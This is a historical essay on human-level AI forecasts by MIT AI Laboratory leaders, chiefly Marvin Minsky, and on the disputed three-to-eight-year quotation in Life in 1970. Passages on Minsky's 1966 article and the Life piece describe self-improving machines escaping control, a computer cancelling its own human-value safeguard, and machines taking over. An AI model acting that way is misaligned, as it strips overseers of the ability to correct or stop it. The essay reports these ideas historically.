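# Forecasts of human-level AI by the leaders of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and how they fared

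## The laboratory, its leaders and what counts as a forecast

The Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was one of the three main centers of AI research in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, along with groups at Stanford and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Its best-known leader was the mathematician Marvin Minsky. Between 1961 and the early 1970s, Minsky and his colleagues predicted, or were reported as predicting, that machines would match human intelligence within a lifetime, within a generation or, in a disputed sentence that *Life* magazine printed on 20 November 1970, within three to eight years. Such a machine is usually called human-level AI, meaning that it can do the range of mental tasks an average adult can, rather than excelling at only one.

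### From a room and a keypunch to a laboratory

The group began in the fall of 1958, when Minsky and John McCarthy were both assistant professors at MIT. McCarthy (1979) recalled in *History of Lisp* that they never wrote a proposal. Jerome Wiesner, the director of MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, had a military contract that left him free to start new projects, and he asked them what they needed. They wanted a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, the machine that punched programs into cards. Later accounts often put the founding in 1959, including the Computer History Museum's and *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history that draws on interviews. The earlier year has better support, because McCarthy was there and Wiesner (1971), by then MIT's provost, also gave 1958.

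Minsky told the Academy of Achievement that the project had no director in those years. Whichever of him and McCarthy was in that day answered questions, and their answers sometimes differed. McCarthy left in 1962 to start the Stanford laboratory. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had spent five years in Geneva studying child development with the psychologist Jean Piaget, arrived soon afterwards and ran the group with Minsky for about a decade in the same informal way. Either man could therefore make a remark without the other's consent and have it taken as the laboratory's view.

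In 1963 the group joined Project MAC, a large MIT computing project funded by ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency (renamed DARPA in the early 1970s). J.C.R. Licklider, the ARPA official who started the funding, was a friend and former teacher of Minsky's. Project MAC existed mainly to develop time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, but about a third of its ARPA money went to the AI group. Chiou and colleagues put the new funding at roughly a hundred times what the group's first sponsors had given.

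The two halves of the project never had much in common. By 1970 the AI group had built its own time-sharing system and was short of space, and Minsky was complaining that its funding came through slowly. The group became a separate laboratory that year. Wiesner announced this formally on 25 January 1971, naming Minsky and Papert as co-directors and ARPA, NASA and the National Science Foundation as funders. The *Life* article had come out two months earlier.

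Their joint tenure ended soon after that. Minsky explained in his 1983 *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition* that the mood at ARPA changed in the early 1970s and neither he nor Papert could deal with it. Patrick Winston, who had written his thesis with Minsky, could, so they made him director. Winston held the post from 1972 to 1997, according to MIT News' *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT’s Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, dies*. The best-known forecasts all predate the handover.

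### Symbols and blocks

The laboratory's approach was symbolic AI, in which a program follows human-written rules to manipulate symbols that stand for words, quantities or objects. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a progress report from about 1964, Minsky described the method as programming the computer "to deal directly with the necessary abstractions" instead of simulating what might go on in a brain. When nobody knew a direct method for solving a problem, the program searched through possible solutions. There were usually far too many to try, so the programmer supplied heuristics, rules of thumb that broke one enormous search into several smaller ones.

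A good example is STUDENT, a program that Bobrow (1964) described in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, a thesis that Minsky supervised. It solved algebra story problems written in a restricted form of English. In a sample problem from O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, a textbook chapter on the program, the reader learns in one sentence that Tom runs 45 advertisements and that squaring 20% of that figure and doubling the result gives his number of customers. STUDENT gave the correct answer, 2 × (0.20 × 45)² = 162. The hard part is turning the sentence into an equation, and the calculation after that doesn't depend on what a customer is.

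By 1970 much of the laboratory's work took place in the blocks world, a simplified setting of toy blocks in which programs saw, moved and talked about objects. *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) described a system that looked at a pile of real blocks partly hiding one another, worked out the arrangement, took the pile apart and rebuilt it in mirror image. In SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's 1970 program that followed typed English commands, the blocks existed only inside the computer. When told to build a steeple, meaning a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU planned to find a cube, put another on it and put a pyramid on top. The plan did not need to mention the case where the first cube already had something on it, because Winograd had given the program general rules about support. An object needed free space to sit on,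 and if there was none, the program made some by moving whatever was in the way. The same rules then applied to each object it moved.

Much of SHRDLU's success depended on its simple setting. Its rules assumed that every object rested on just one other, so the program could not handle an arch or a bridge. Minsky and Papert did not know how hard it would be to add these, but they expected that doing it piecemeal would be difficult because all the rules about building assumed single support.

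### Why general intelligence looked close

Most people find algebra, calculus, chess and logic hard, and schools and colleges treat skill in them as a sign of intelligence. Programs made quick progress in all of them. In *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus*, Slagle reported that his program SAINT solved 52 of the 54 problems it attempted from MIT final examinations, at an average of two minutes each. Richard Greenblatt, an MIT undergraduate, wrote a chess program that beat some human opponents. At RAND, Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon had a program that proved theorems in logic. Since machines could already do what takes a bright student years to learn, it was natural to think they would soon do what any child can.

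That inference holds only if the same tasks are hard for people and machines, and the laboratory's own experience was evidence against this. Minsky and Papert recalled in 1971 that only several years earlier they had struggled to make a computer see anything at all. They were proud when it could see a single well-lit cube, without shadows, clearly enough to add it to a tower, even though SAINT had passed its calculus examinations years before.

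A second assumption was that AI lacked only skilled people and better machines. In the progress report of about 1964, Minsky wrote that the field was "limited only by the amount of qualified effort" and by the machines of the day. If so, human-level AI needed no new ideas, only staff and hardware, and one could put a date on its arrival. Later work made this look doubtful. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* in Communications of the ACM, notes that when AI researchers applied the mathematics of computational complexity to their favorite problems, they kept finding them to be NP-complete or worse. The computation that known methods require for such problems can explode as the problem grows, so success on a small case is little evidence that the same method will work on a large one.

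### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a certain date. To score one, a reader needs an event that observers could recognize, a date, some measure of the speaker's confidence, and a speaker who acknowledges the statement as their own.

In an invented example, a researcher signs this statement in 1970: "By the end of 1980 a single program will equal the median adult on these three published tests of reading, arithmetic and everyday reasoning. I put the chance at 80 percent." In January 1981 anyone can check the forecast by giving programs the tests. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If no program passes, the researcher scores 0.8² = 0.64, and a colleague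 who had said 20 percent scores 0.2² = 0.04. One miss proves little about the researcher's judgment, and it takes a run of forecasts to assess it, since even someone who judges perfectly will miss about one in five forecasts made at 80 percent.

The softer sentence "Within a generation, machines may match human intelligence" is harder to score, though a casual reader might see little difference. "May" is compatible with a 5 percent chance and with a 95 percent chance, so the squared error of a miss could be 0.0025 or 0.9025. "Within a generation" could mean by 1990, by 2000 or later. "Match human intelligence" comes with no test, which matters because people's idea of what requires intelligence can change. Minsky observed in 1983 that once Slagle had shown how to program calculus, calculus no longer seemed to need so much intelligence, and he called intelligence a "moving horizon". Unless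 the forecaster sets the standard beforehand, skeptics can dismiss any success as mere technique, and enthusiasts can accuse them of changing the standard.

Real forecasts of the period fall somewhere between the two invented ones. In 1955 Minsky, McCarthy and two others proposed the summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The forecast has clear authors and a clear date, but it is unclear what would count as a significant advance. Mitchell judges in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that the meeting produced no such dramatic advance. That seems right, but an organizer could disagree without contradicting the proposal's wording.

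Simon's 1960 forecast is much easier to score. Haigh quotes him as expecting machines that could take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". The event is demanding, the deadline falls before 1985, and the forecast was wrong. Simon gave no probability, but he wrote "we shall", which leaves little room for doubt.

Ownership can be the hardest of the four to establish. People own the forecasts they write and sign. Ownership is less clear when the source is a reporter's account of a conversation or a document written by several people, such as the 1971 proposal to ARPA, whose cover names Minsky and Papert "(and staff)".

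### The kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

Signed publications are the best evidence of who claimed what, but authors tend to hedge when they choose their own words, and hardly anyone in the 1960s attached a probability to a forecast. A magazine quotation is usually blunter, but a journalist has selected it and perhaps rephrased it. Proposals to ARPA show what the laboratory told its funder it meant to do next. The 1971 proposal sets out directions for 1972, such as getting the vision system to use shadows as information. But Haigh notes that ARPA funded such groups without any commitment to specific deliverables, so a list of directions can fall well short of a forecast. Proposals are also requests for money, and Minsky wrote that in the early 1970s the agency even tried to influence what went into them.

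Contemporaries' judgments show how the forecasts sounded at the time, but most of those who left a record had a stake. They were either colleagues who shared the ambition or critics with a case to make, and critics naturally quote the most extravagant line. Descriptions of programs and demonstrations show what machines could do when the forecasts came due. The performances were real, but the builders picked the examples, and Minsky said that project after project left no written record. Funding records list sums and years but not motives, so a cut that follows a failed forecast may have had some other cause.

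Later recollections offer many motives but are least reliable on dates and exact wording. Minsky warned that his memory was "as treacherous as anyone's". The same essay dates McCarthy's departure from MIT to around 1964, while Chiou and colleagues give 1962. Accounts of the founding also differ. McCarthy remembered asking for a room, staff and a keypunch, but Joel Moses, who joined the group later, told the student historians in 2001 that the founders had asked for $50,000. Minsky discussed ARPA's changing attitudes in *Oral history interview with Marvin L. Minsky* (1989), nineteen years after the *Life* article. Recollections this inconsistent cannot settle on their own whether somebody said "three to eight years" or something milder.

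Several researchers have collected AI forecasts and compared them, which is needed to tell whether the MIT group was unusual. They had to turn loose phrases into dates, and they could include only forecasts that others had preserved, which are more likely to be spectacular misses than dull forecasts that were about right.

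## Forecasts published under the leaders' own names, 1961 to 1969

Minsky published a great deal about AI in the 1960s but seldom said when human-level AI would arrive. Two of his statements give a rough timeframe. A 1961 remark put its arrival within a lifetime, and a 1967 textbook put it within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces both in a study of past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He checked many of the forecasts against the original publications and often found that later accounts did not match them.

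### A survey that declined to guess

Minsky's long survey of the field, published in January 1961 in the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IRE*, is the natural place to look for a forecast. In a 2011 interview, *Developing ideas of intelligence in the 1960s*, Minsky said he had tried to write a book about how intelligence works but "didn't know enough", so he wrote a long paper instead.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky wrote that he believed people were "on the threshold of an era" that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence and "quite possibly" dominate. He noted that people described computers both as a danger that might overwhelm mankind and as hopelessly dull, and that the few machines doing intellectual work were only proving unremarkable theorems, playing games and telling hand-printed letters apart. He still thought the excitement was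 justified, but he declined to forecast further, writing that "our purpose is not to guess about what the future may bring".

His optimism rested on planning as a way to reduce search. Chess involves some 10¹²⁰ move choices, and he calculated that a computer built from every particle in the galaxy would still take impossibly long to go through them, so faster hardware alone would not be enough. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps to solve, with ten choices at each step. A blind search faces 10²⁰ paths. If the program can first find four intermediate results on the way to the solution, they divide the problem into five stretches of four steps, with 10⁴ paths in each. The program searches the stretches one after another, so the numbers add, and the total is 50,000. A planning method would therefore be worthwhile even if it failed a million times before it worked.

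This arithmetic explains why Minsky thought the problem could be solved, but it doesn't help predict when. It assumes a program that can find the four intermediate results, and nobody knew how long it would take to learn to write one. Minsky was confident that "sooner or later" people would combine many such devices into programs of great problem-solving ability. He gave no date for this either, so a failure to produce such a program by a given year could not refute him.

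The paper's firmest forecast is in a footnote and concerns a rival method. Some researchers were building networks of simple, brain-like elements that started with little structure and learned the rest. Minsky expected that in problem-solving power these would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs. The many strong neural networks built since then contradict this forecast, though a defender could reply that he had much smaller networks in mind. In 1969 he and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book with proofs of what simple networks could not do. Minsky was therefore willing to make firm predictions in technical publications when he felt sure, but those in the survey were about methods and gave no dates.

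### "Within our lifetime"

He went further the same year. Muehlhauser quotes him as "very optimistic about the eventual outcome" of work on getting machines to solve intellectual problems, and as saying, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He added that he believed Herbert Simon and his colleagues shared this view.

Minsky probably said this aloud, though some accounts have him writing it. Muehlhauser introduces it as something Minsky said, and the appeal to Simon sounds like part of a discussion. The most likely setting is a lecture series that MIT's School of Industrial Management held in the spring of 1961 for the institute's centennial, which Greenberger (1962) turned into a book, *Computers and the world of the future*. If so, the words appeared under Minsky's name, but he improvised them.

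Surpassing people in general intelligence is more demanding than matching them, and it is also hard to recognize. In the January survey Minsky had written that to him intelligence meant "little more than the complex of performances which we happen to respect" and do not understand. This is the "moving horizon" that he described again in 1983, and it may leave no agreed moment when a machine has passed anyone. In *Time Is*, the text of a talk to a military electronics conference in September 1964, a speaker from outside MIT argued that people must agree in advance on what would count as a demonstration of machine intelligence, but after asking his colleagues he despaired of ever getting them to agree. Some would have been satisfied with a machine that could outperform some human being, which is much easier than surpassing "us".

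The forecast's deadline depends on whose lifetime counts. Minsky was 33, and a man of that age could expect to live until about 2000. He died on 24 January 2016, aged 88, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky*, so the forecast ran until then if he meant only his own lifetime. A 20-year-old student in the audience might still be alive in the 2030s.

His confidence is the hardest part of the forecast to determine. He was "very optimistic" about the "eventual outcome", which he did not date, and his dated sentence uses "may", which fits almost any probability. Nothing that happened by 2000 or 2016 could refute that sentence as he phrased it, because a critic would have to show that there was never any real chance of its coming true. He was no more specific in an exchange that year with John Pierce of Bell Labs, when he offered bets on what existing computers could do but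 set no time limit on them.

### A threshold at an unknown distance

In a passage that Scientific American has reprinted from his 1966 article for general readers, Minsky argued that a machine with a model of its own workings could use its problem-solving power to improve itself. He wrote that the programs of the day were "not quite smart enough" for this and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once programs could genuinely improve themselves, he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin, and he doubted that people could be sure of keeping control of the result.

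He thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on the social effects of computers, quotes him as writing that "it is hard to say how close we are to this threshold", but that the world would not be the same once machines crossed it.

In this article, Minsky forecasts that if programs can really improve themselves, they will improve quickly and overtake people. Because the forecast is conditional, the passing of years does not test it. A program that could really rewrite itself but got no better, or got better only slowly, would count against it. The phrase "not quite smart enough" suggests that Minsky thought the gap was small, but he gave no year in the article.

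### "Within a generation"

Minsky (1967) made a forecast on the second page of his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, before the mathematics began. He told students that they were living through a technological revolution, the mechanization of intellectual processes. It had begun, he wrote, with machines that played games or learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems, and dealt with ordinary language. MIT had its own examples in Greenblatt's chess program, Slagle's SAINT and Bobrow's STUDENT. Minsky was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved".

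Minsky did not define a generation, but the usual 25 to 30 years gives a deadline between 1992 and 1997. "I am convinced" is much stronger than "may". If "I am convinced" means a probability of at least 90 percent, a missed forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible score.

He was now more confident, but he was predicting something easier to achieve. In 1961 he had talked of machines surpassing people. Now he predicted only that machines would enter most areas of mental work, which could mean that one program would do algebra, another chess and a third translation, with no single machine able to do them all. A collection of specialists like that is not human-level AI. The second half of the sentence suggests a stronger claim, since someone who has "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence ought to be able to create one. Even so,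 solving the problem could mean understanding how to build such a machine without yet having built it.

Unlike the 1961 remark, the forecast can be refuted. "Few" and "substantially" leave room for argument in borderline cases, but a large shortfall would contradict the forecast however those words are read. In 1997 it was not hard to list many ordinary kinds of thinking that no program could manage, and such a list was a good case against the forecast.

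Popular accounts have made the sentence blunter. American Heritage (2001) quotes it as "within a generation the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", omitting "I am convinced" and the clause about compartments of intellect without marking the cut. The first omission makes a personal conviction read as a statement of fact, and the second removes the only hint of what "substantially solved" meant. The article also says that Minsky was "cocky enough to add" that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". Muehlhauser's longer extract from the page does not include this remark. Without a source, it does not belong among Minsky's published forecasts, and it would be hard to score anyway because it is a joke.

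In 1966 Minsky found it "hard to say" how close machines were, yet in 1967 he was convinced that a generation would be enough. He may have changed his mind, or been less careful with students than with magazine readers. But he could also have believed both at once. Someone who thinks the breakthrough could come in five years or in twenty-five will find its distance hard to judge and still be sure that it will come within a generation. If Minsky thought this way, the generation was an outer limit, and his best single guess may have been much earlier.

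### A lecture, a film and a reported ten-year goal

Muehlhauser quotes no forecast from Minsky's 1969 Turing Award lecture, *Form and Content in Computer Science*, which dealt largely with formalism in computing and the teaching of mathematics. Muehlhauser also quotes no statement that Minsky signed at the time about Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), on which Minsky advised. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, Minsky's job was to make HAL 9000, the film's talking computer, as realistic as the consensus predictions of the time allowed. The film is therefore some evidence of what researchers thought plausible for 2001, but weak evidence of what Minsky himself expected, since a consultant does not choose the title or sign the script.

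The shortest deadline linked to a founder of the MIT group in these years is ten years, and it comes secondhand. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that McCarthy, when he started the Stanford project in 1963, meant to have "a fully intelligent machine in a decade", a goal that Moravec called "then-plausible". The goal is clear enough and its deadline would be 1973, but it was for a different laboratory, since McCarthy had left MIT by then. Moravec was a schoolboy in 1963 and wrote his account 25 years later. A goal is also different from a forecast, because people often adopt goals that they expect to miss, and "then-plausible" is Moravec's judgment.

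Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were similar to Minsky's and Simon's, based on Moravec's sentence and McCarthy's 2006 remark that AI had turned out "harder than we thought". This evidence makes it likely that McCarthy was an optimist, but it does not show that he made the ten-year forecast. No 1960s publication in which he commits himself to it has come to light.

### The papers that gave no dates

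These statements are a small sample of what AI researchers published. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early papers contain nothing about how soon their authors expected human-level AI. The MIT group's reports fit this pattern. In the progress report of about 1964, Minsky wrote that the group's purpose was to find ways to make machines solve problems that people usually think require intelligence, and he gave no deadline. Quoting only the dated statements may therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

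An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 20 out of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within 30 years and 80 do not. Half of the optimists publish their view because they have something exciting to say. Only one in twenty doubters does, because they have less reason to raise the subject. The published record then holds ten optimists and four doubters, and a historian who counts them will conclude that about 70 percent of the field was optimistic, when only 20 percent was.

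Muehlhauser thinks something like this is possible. One of the few doubters he found in print was Claude Shannon, whom the 1964 progress report lists as a member of the MIT group. But researchers who published no forecasts did not necessarily have doubts, since someone writing a paper about a calculus program had no need to mention the year 2000.

Surveys are the best check on how typical such optimism was, because they also reach people who would not have volunteered an opinion. The earliest dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers to show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. Minsky's generation of 25 to 30 years falls inside the middle group, so at least a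 quarter and at most about three fifths of the respondents were as optimistic as he had been in 1967. Some may have become less optimistic in the five years after his book, and they were not asked how sure they were. Even so, the survey suggests that many in the field shared Minsky's optimism, while many others expected a much longer wait.

The objection is therefore a good one against using Minsky's sentences to describe AI researchers in general. It is weaker against using them to describe Minsky, since other people's silence does not change what he published. But a reader who knows only the 1967 sentence will miss that he refused to guess in January 1961 and in 1966 called the distance hard to judge.

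### What a signature can establish

By 1967 Minsky had told students in his own book that he was convinced AI was a generation away. He could correct the text before it went to press, so it establishes his public position. It is also the shortest deadline in the signed statements by him that Muehlhauser collected, so a claim that he expected human-level AI in under ten years needs other evidence.

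Minsky's published forecasts are a poor guide to the odds he would have given in private. He never published a probability, and he could have written the 1967 sentence whether he put the chance at 60 percent or 95 percent. His audience may also have affected what he said. He declined to guess in a technical survey for engineers, but gave a date in what was probably a public discussion and in the opening pages of a textbook, where an author wants to interest newcomers. He may have exaggerated for newcomers, or he may have held back with the engineers and told the students what he really thought.

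## The Life magazine article of November 1970

No one has found a forecast signed by Minsky that put human-level AI less than a generation away. The much shorter deadline that people usually quote comes from Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature in *Life* of 20 November 1970 about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. No tape or notes of the conversation have surfaced, so it is unclear whether Darrach misquoted Minsky or Minsky, who had reasons to disown the remark, did say it.

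### What Darrach printed

Darrach told the story as an eyewitness. A young scientist typed an order at a terminal for the robot to push a block off a platform. The robot's builders called it Shakey because it shook when it moved, though Darrach spelled the name "Shaky". It rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, stopped to look through each open door, and found the platform in the fourth room. The platform was a foot high, too high for the robot's small wheels. After a few seconds the robot turned to a ramp on the other side of the room, pushed it against the platform, closed a gap at one corner, drove up and nudged the block off. Darrach wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realized that the machine was thinking the same thing he was.

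Darrach judged that the task would challenge a lively four-year-old, and he went on to make larger claims. He wrote that with the right equipment and some basic instructions, the robot could roam the moon for months without a signal from Earth, collecting rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices, and that a few added equations would let it recognize a familiar face.

Darrach then introduced Minsky as a 42-year-old polymath who spoke "with quiet certitude", and attributed to him the forecast that "in from three to eight years we will have a machine" whose general intelligence equals that of "an average human being". Minsky supposedly said that such a machine could "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". It would then educate itself at fantastic speed and reach genius level in a few months. A few months after that, its powers would be incalculable.

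The machine would arrive between November 1973 and November 1978, counting from the date of the issue. If "a few months" means six at most, it would reach genius level by May 1979 at the latest and far surpass that level by November 1979.

Darrach wrote that he smiled nervously at how readily he had believed this, then checked the prophecy with other people working on AI. Many thought the timetable "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common remark, which would move the date to 1985. But he reported that all of them agreed such a machine would come and could wipe out war and poverty. He did not name the people who gave him the longer figure.

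The date takes up only a few lines of a long article, and much of the rest describes work at other laboratories. At the University of Texas, the psychologist John Loehlin had built Aldous, a program with three emotions (love, fear and anger), each of which triggered its own response. The Stanford psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby had given a program conflicting beliefs about its father and let it talk to a second program that played the psychiatrist. Also at Stanford, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum were tired of writing a new program for every chemistry problem, so they were teaching the computer to write the programs itself. Lederberg told Darrach he thought this would work in any field.

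The article moves from programs that write programs to its longest argument, which is about human control of computers. Darrach began by noting that the telephone and power grids, the airlines and the food supply already relied on computers. He expected planners, generals and diplomats to hand over more and more decisions to computers because they were faster and cheaper. He saw no guarantee that the machines would decide in people's interests. Engineers could program a computer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer able to write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled the test, even without malice.

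The researchers at Project MAC added that a computer able to program another would soon be followed by one able to design a better computer than itself, and so on without limit. Darrach quoted Minsky as fearing that this spiral "could get out of control". Large computers were already hard to monitor in 1970, and unplugging more advanced ones would not be simple. Minsky said that switching off a system that ran a country's economy or defenses would be like cutting off its food supply, and that the Russians, only about three years behind in AI, would then have the United States at their mercy. If the computers did take over, he said, people might never get control back, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". He and Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything society needed to survive.

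Darrach also reported that many computer scientists, most of them hardware engineers, regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla", and that other experts seriously doubted circuits would ever capture the finer workings of the mind. He noted that Shakey knew about 100 words of written English, that no program could handle a large vocabulary, and that computers had trouble telling spoken words from noise. He nevertheless ended ominously, with the memory researcher Ross Quillian saying that if people and machines ever came into conflict, his loyalty would go to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose.

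### Five tasks as a definition

The list of five tasks, whoever composed it, is the most concrete description of human-level AI attributed to the MIT group in these years. In his 1967 textbook, Minsky did not describe what a machine would do once researchers had "substantially solved" the problem. The *Life* list names things that ordinary people do, and a single machine would have to do all of them.

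The tasks are also unlike those that programs had done well. Reading Shakespeare requires working out why a character lies as well as what the words mean. Playing office politics means guessing what colleagues want while hiding one's own aims, perhaps for months. To grease a car, a machine must find the fittings underneath and reach them with a tool, so it needs at least an arm. This physical requirement goes beyond the usual definition of human-level AI, which covers only what people do by thinking.

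None of the five tasks has a stated standard for success. A phonograph can tell a joke if reciting one counts, and the task is hard only if the machine must choose or invent a joke that suits its listeners. "Have a fight" could mean a brawl or an argument between spouses. Many people of average intelligence had never read Shakespeare or greased a car, so the list probably gives examples of what such a person could learn to do if necessary. On that reading, a machine built specially for the five tasks would not fulfil the forecast.

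These gaps matter less than they might, because a forecast can clearly fail even when its success would be hard to confirm. If no machine in 1978 could do any of the five tasks recognizably, nobody would need to agree on what counts as a good joke. The sentence also gives a firm date, and "we will have" leaves little doubt about the speaker's confidence, so in those respects it is easier to score than anything Minsky signed. However, nobody can say for certain whose forecast it is.

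### Minsky's denial and the missing rebuttal

Muehlhauser went through the main histories of the field and collected accounts disputing the quotation. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history of AI that Minsky was "so exercised" by the article that he wrote a long rebuttal and denied quotations that it attributed to him. Daniel Crevier wrote in a 1993 history that Minsky "vehemently" denied the three-to-eight-year statement as soon as he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. In a 1990s interview, which the Chess Programming Wiki lists as *Scientist on the Set*, Minsky said the quotation was "made up". The interviewer was David Stork, editor of *HAL's Legacy*, a book about the computer in the film *2001*.

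Muehlhauser asked in 2016 whether anyone still had a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, and in December 2026 none was easy to find online, although one could well survive in an archive. The passages he quotes from McCorduck and Crevier include none of its text. It is unclear whether Minsky sent it to *Life*, to colleagues or to both, and whether *Life* printed it or any other complaint. The magazine's letters columns from the weeks after 20 November would be the place to check for a printed complaint.

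Without the text of the rebuttal, historians do not know exactly what Minsky denied. McCorduck wrote of "quotations" in the plural, so Minsky may have rejected the warnings about control as well as the date. He may have said that he never spoke to Darrach, though none of the testimony that Muehlhauser quotes goes that far. Or he may have admitted the conversation but complained that Darrach had left out a condition. If he gave his own estimate in the rebuttal, it would be the best evidence of what he expected in 1970.

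The timing counts in Minsky's favor. If Crevier is right that Minsky objected on seeing the article, he did so three years before the earliest of the forecast dates, so he was not trying to escape a forecast that had already failed. But he had other reasons to be embarrassed. His colleagues thought the article ridiculous, and a promise of human-level AI by 1978 was awkward in a mass-market magazine while the laboratory was asking ARPA for its next round of money. Worse, Darrach had quoted him as saying of the people at the Pentagon who paid for most AI research, "I have warned them again and again", and "they don't seem to understand". Minsky might well have wanted to disown those remarks even if he had made them.

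Some invented numbers illustrate how much Minsky's denial can prove. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that Minsky did or did not say the sentence. If he did not say it, he would almost certainly deny it, say 95 times in 100. If he did say it, he might still deny it after seeing how it looked in print, say 50 times in 100. Given the denial, the odds that he never said it are 95 to 50, or about 66 percent. If an embarrassed Minsky would have denied a true quotation 80 times in 100, the figure falls to 54 percent, and if he would have done so only 10 times in 100, it rises to 90 percent. Hardly anyone would dispute the 95, so the answer depends almost entirely on how likely Minsky was to deny a true quotation that embarrassed him, which no document can measure.

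### How reliable was the reporter?

The errors that critics have found in the article differ in how much they bear on the quotation. Some are slips, such as crediting the founding idea of computing to "Ronald Turing" instead of Alan Turing and misspelling the robot's name as "Shaky". These show that neither Darrach nor his editors checked simple facts, but a reporter who makes such mistakes can still accurately record what someone has just told him. The misspelling may suggest that Darrach was working from what he heard at SRI, since that is the natural spelling for someone who has never seen the name written.

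The article's exaggerations are more serious. Muehlhauser calls the passage about roaming the moon absurd, and cites Crevier's comment that the real robot "could barely negotiate straight corridors". Darrach also exaggerated in his own voice, predicting that MIT's chess program would "probably master the masters" in four or five years. A writer this prone to exaggeration could have turned a hedged guess into a firm prediction without noticing.

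The most serious charge comes from Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project. According to McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser quotes, Raphael said that his group was changing from one computer system to another the whole time Darrach was there and "never demonstrated anything for him". If so, Darrach never saw the robot roll down the corridor, and he invented the scene, including the gooseflesh. He would not have needed to invent the task, because SRI had released a film about Shakey in 1969, and the ramp and the platform were the kind of problem the group gave the robot. If Darrach made up what he saw, he could also have made up quotations.

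Raphael was close to the events but not neutral. He had written his doctoral thesis under Minsky at MIT. Darrach had also reported that Raphael, Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson vouched that the robot could do far more than it had shown, a claim Raphael would have wanted to disown in front of colleagues. Still, the physical evidence supports him. A robot that struggled with straight corridors did not travel along one at walking pace, so Darrach at the very least embellished the scene.

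Raphael could speak with authority about what happened at SRI, but he may have known less about the interview with Minsky, which concerned a laboratory on the other side of the country. He said that many of the quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context". Unlike an imaginary quotation, one taken out of context is something the speaker did say, perhaps as a joke or as the optimistic end of a range. McCorduck's verdict that the AI community felt itself the victim of "outright lies" describes how researchers felt about the article, and she was relying on the people it had embarrassed.

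### What speaks for the quotation

The simplest argument that the quotation is authentic is that Minsky was an optimist, as his statements of 1961 and 1967 show. But a reporter who wanted to invent a bold prediction would naturally have attributed it to someone with a reputation for optimism.

A second argument in Darrach's defense is that he said he checked the timetable with other researchers. If he did, people in a small field heard Minsky's supposed figure before publication and could have asked Minsky about it, so checking would have been risky if Darrach had invented the figure. But none of those researchers had been in the room, so they could judge only whether the figure was plausible, not whether Minsky had given it. The only evidence that Darrach checked is his own word.

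The answers Darrach reported look realistic. About a quarter of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected human-level AI within 20 years, so "give us 15 years" could well have been a common remark in 1970, if "common" means perhaps a quarter of the people asked, or more if he talked mainly to enthusiasts. He also had a slight incentive to leave the remark out, because it undercuts the prophecy his story depends on, though a cynic would answer that some doubt makes a sensational story more believable.

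The other remarks in the article are better evidence. Darrach has Minsky repeat, in blunter words, the warning about self-improving machines that Minsky had published in *Scientific American* in 1966. The machine in the article educates itself, passes genius level within months and becomes too much for "man's limited mind" to manage. The two warnings are too similar to be a coincidence, so Darrach had either talked to Minsky or read him.

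The date is still unsupported. The 1966 article gave no year, and everything in the *Life* passage that matches his earlier writing concerns what would happen after human-level AI arrived. The figure of three to eight years matches nothing he signed, and it is the part he is known to have denied.

Darrach was evidently talking to somebody at the laboratory, because he also got some things right about MIT that he would have been unlikely to know otherwise. He reported that in the fall of 1970 Minsky and Papert had begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, and he quoted Papert as saying that it takes a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb "she didn't have it for lunch". The report fits work that was under way, since Eugene Charniak, one of Minsky's doctoral students, wrote his 1972 thesis on getting programs to understand children's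 stories. Papert's remark is also the kind of example the group used to explain why ordinary language is hard for computers.

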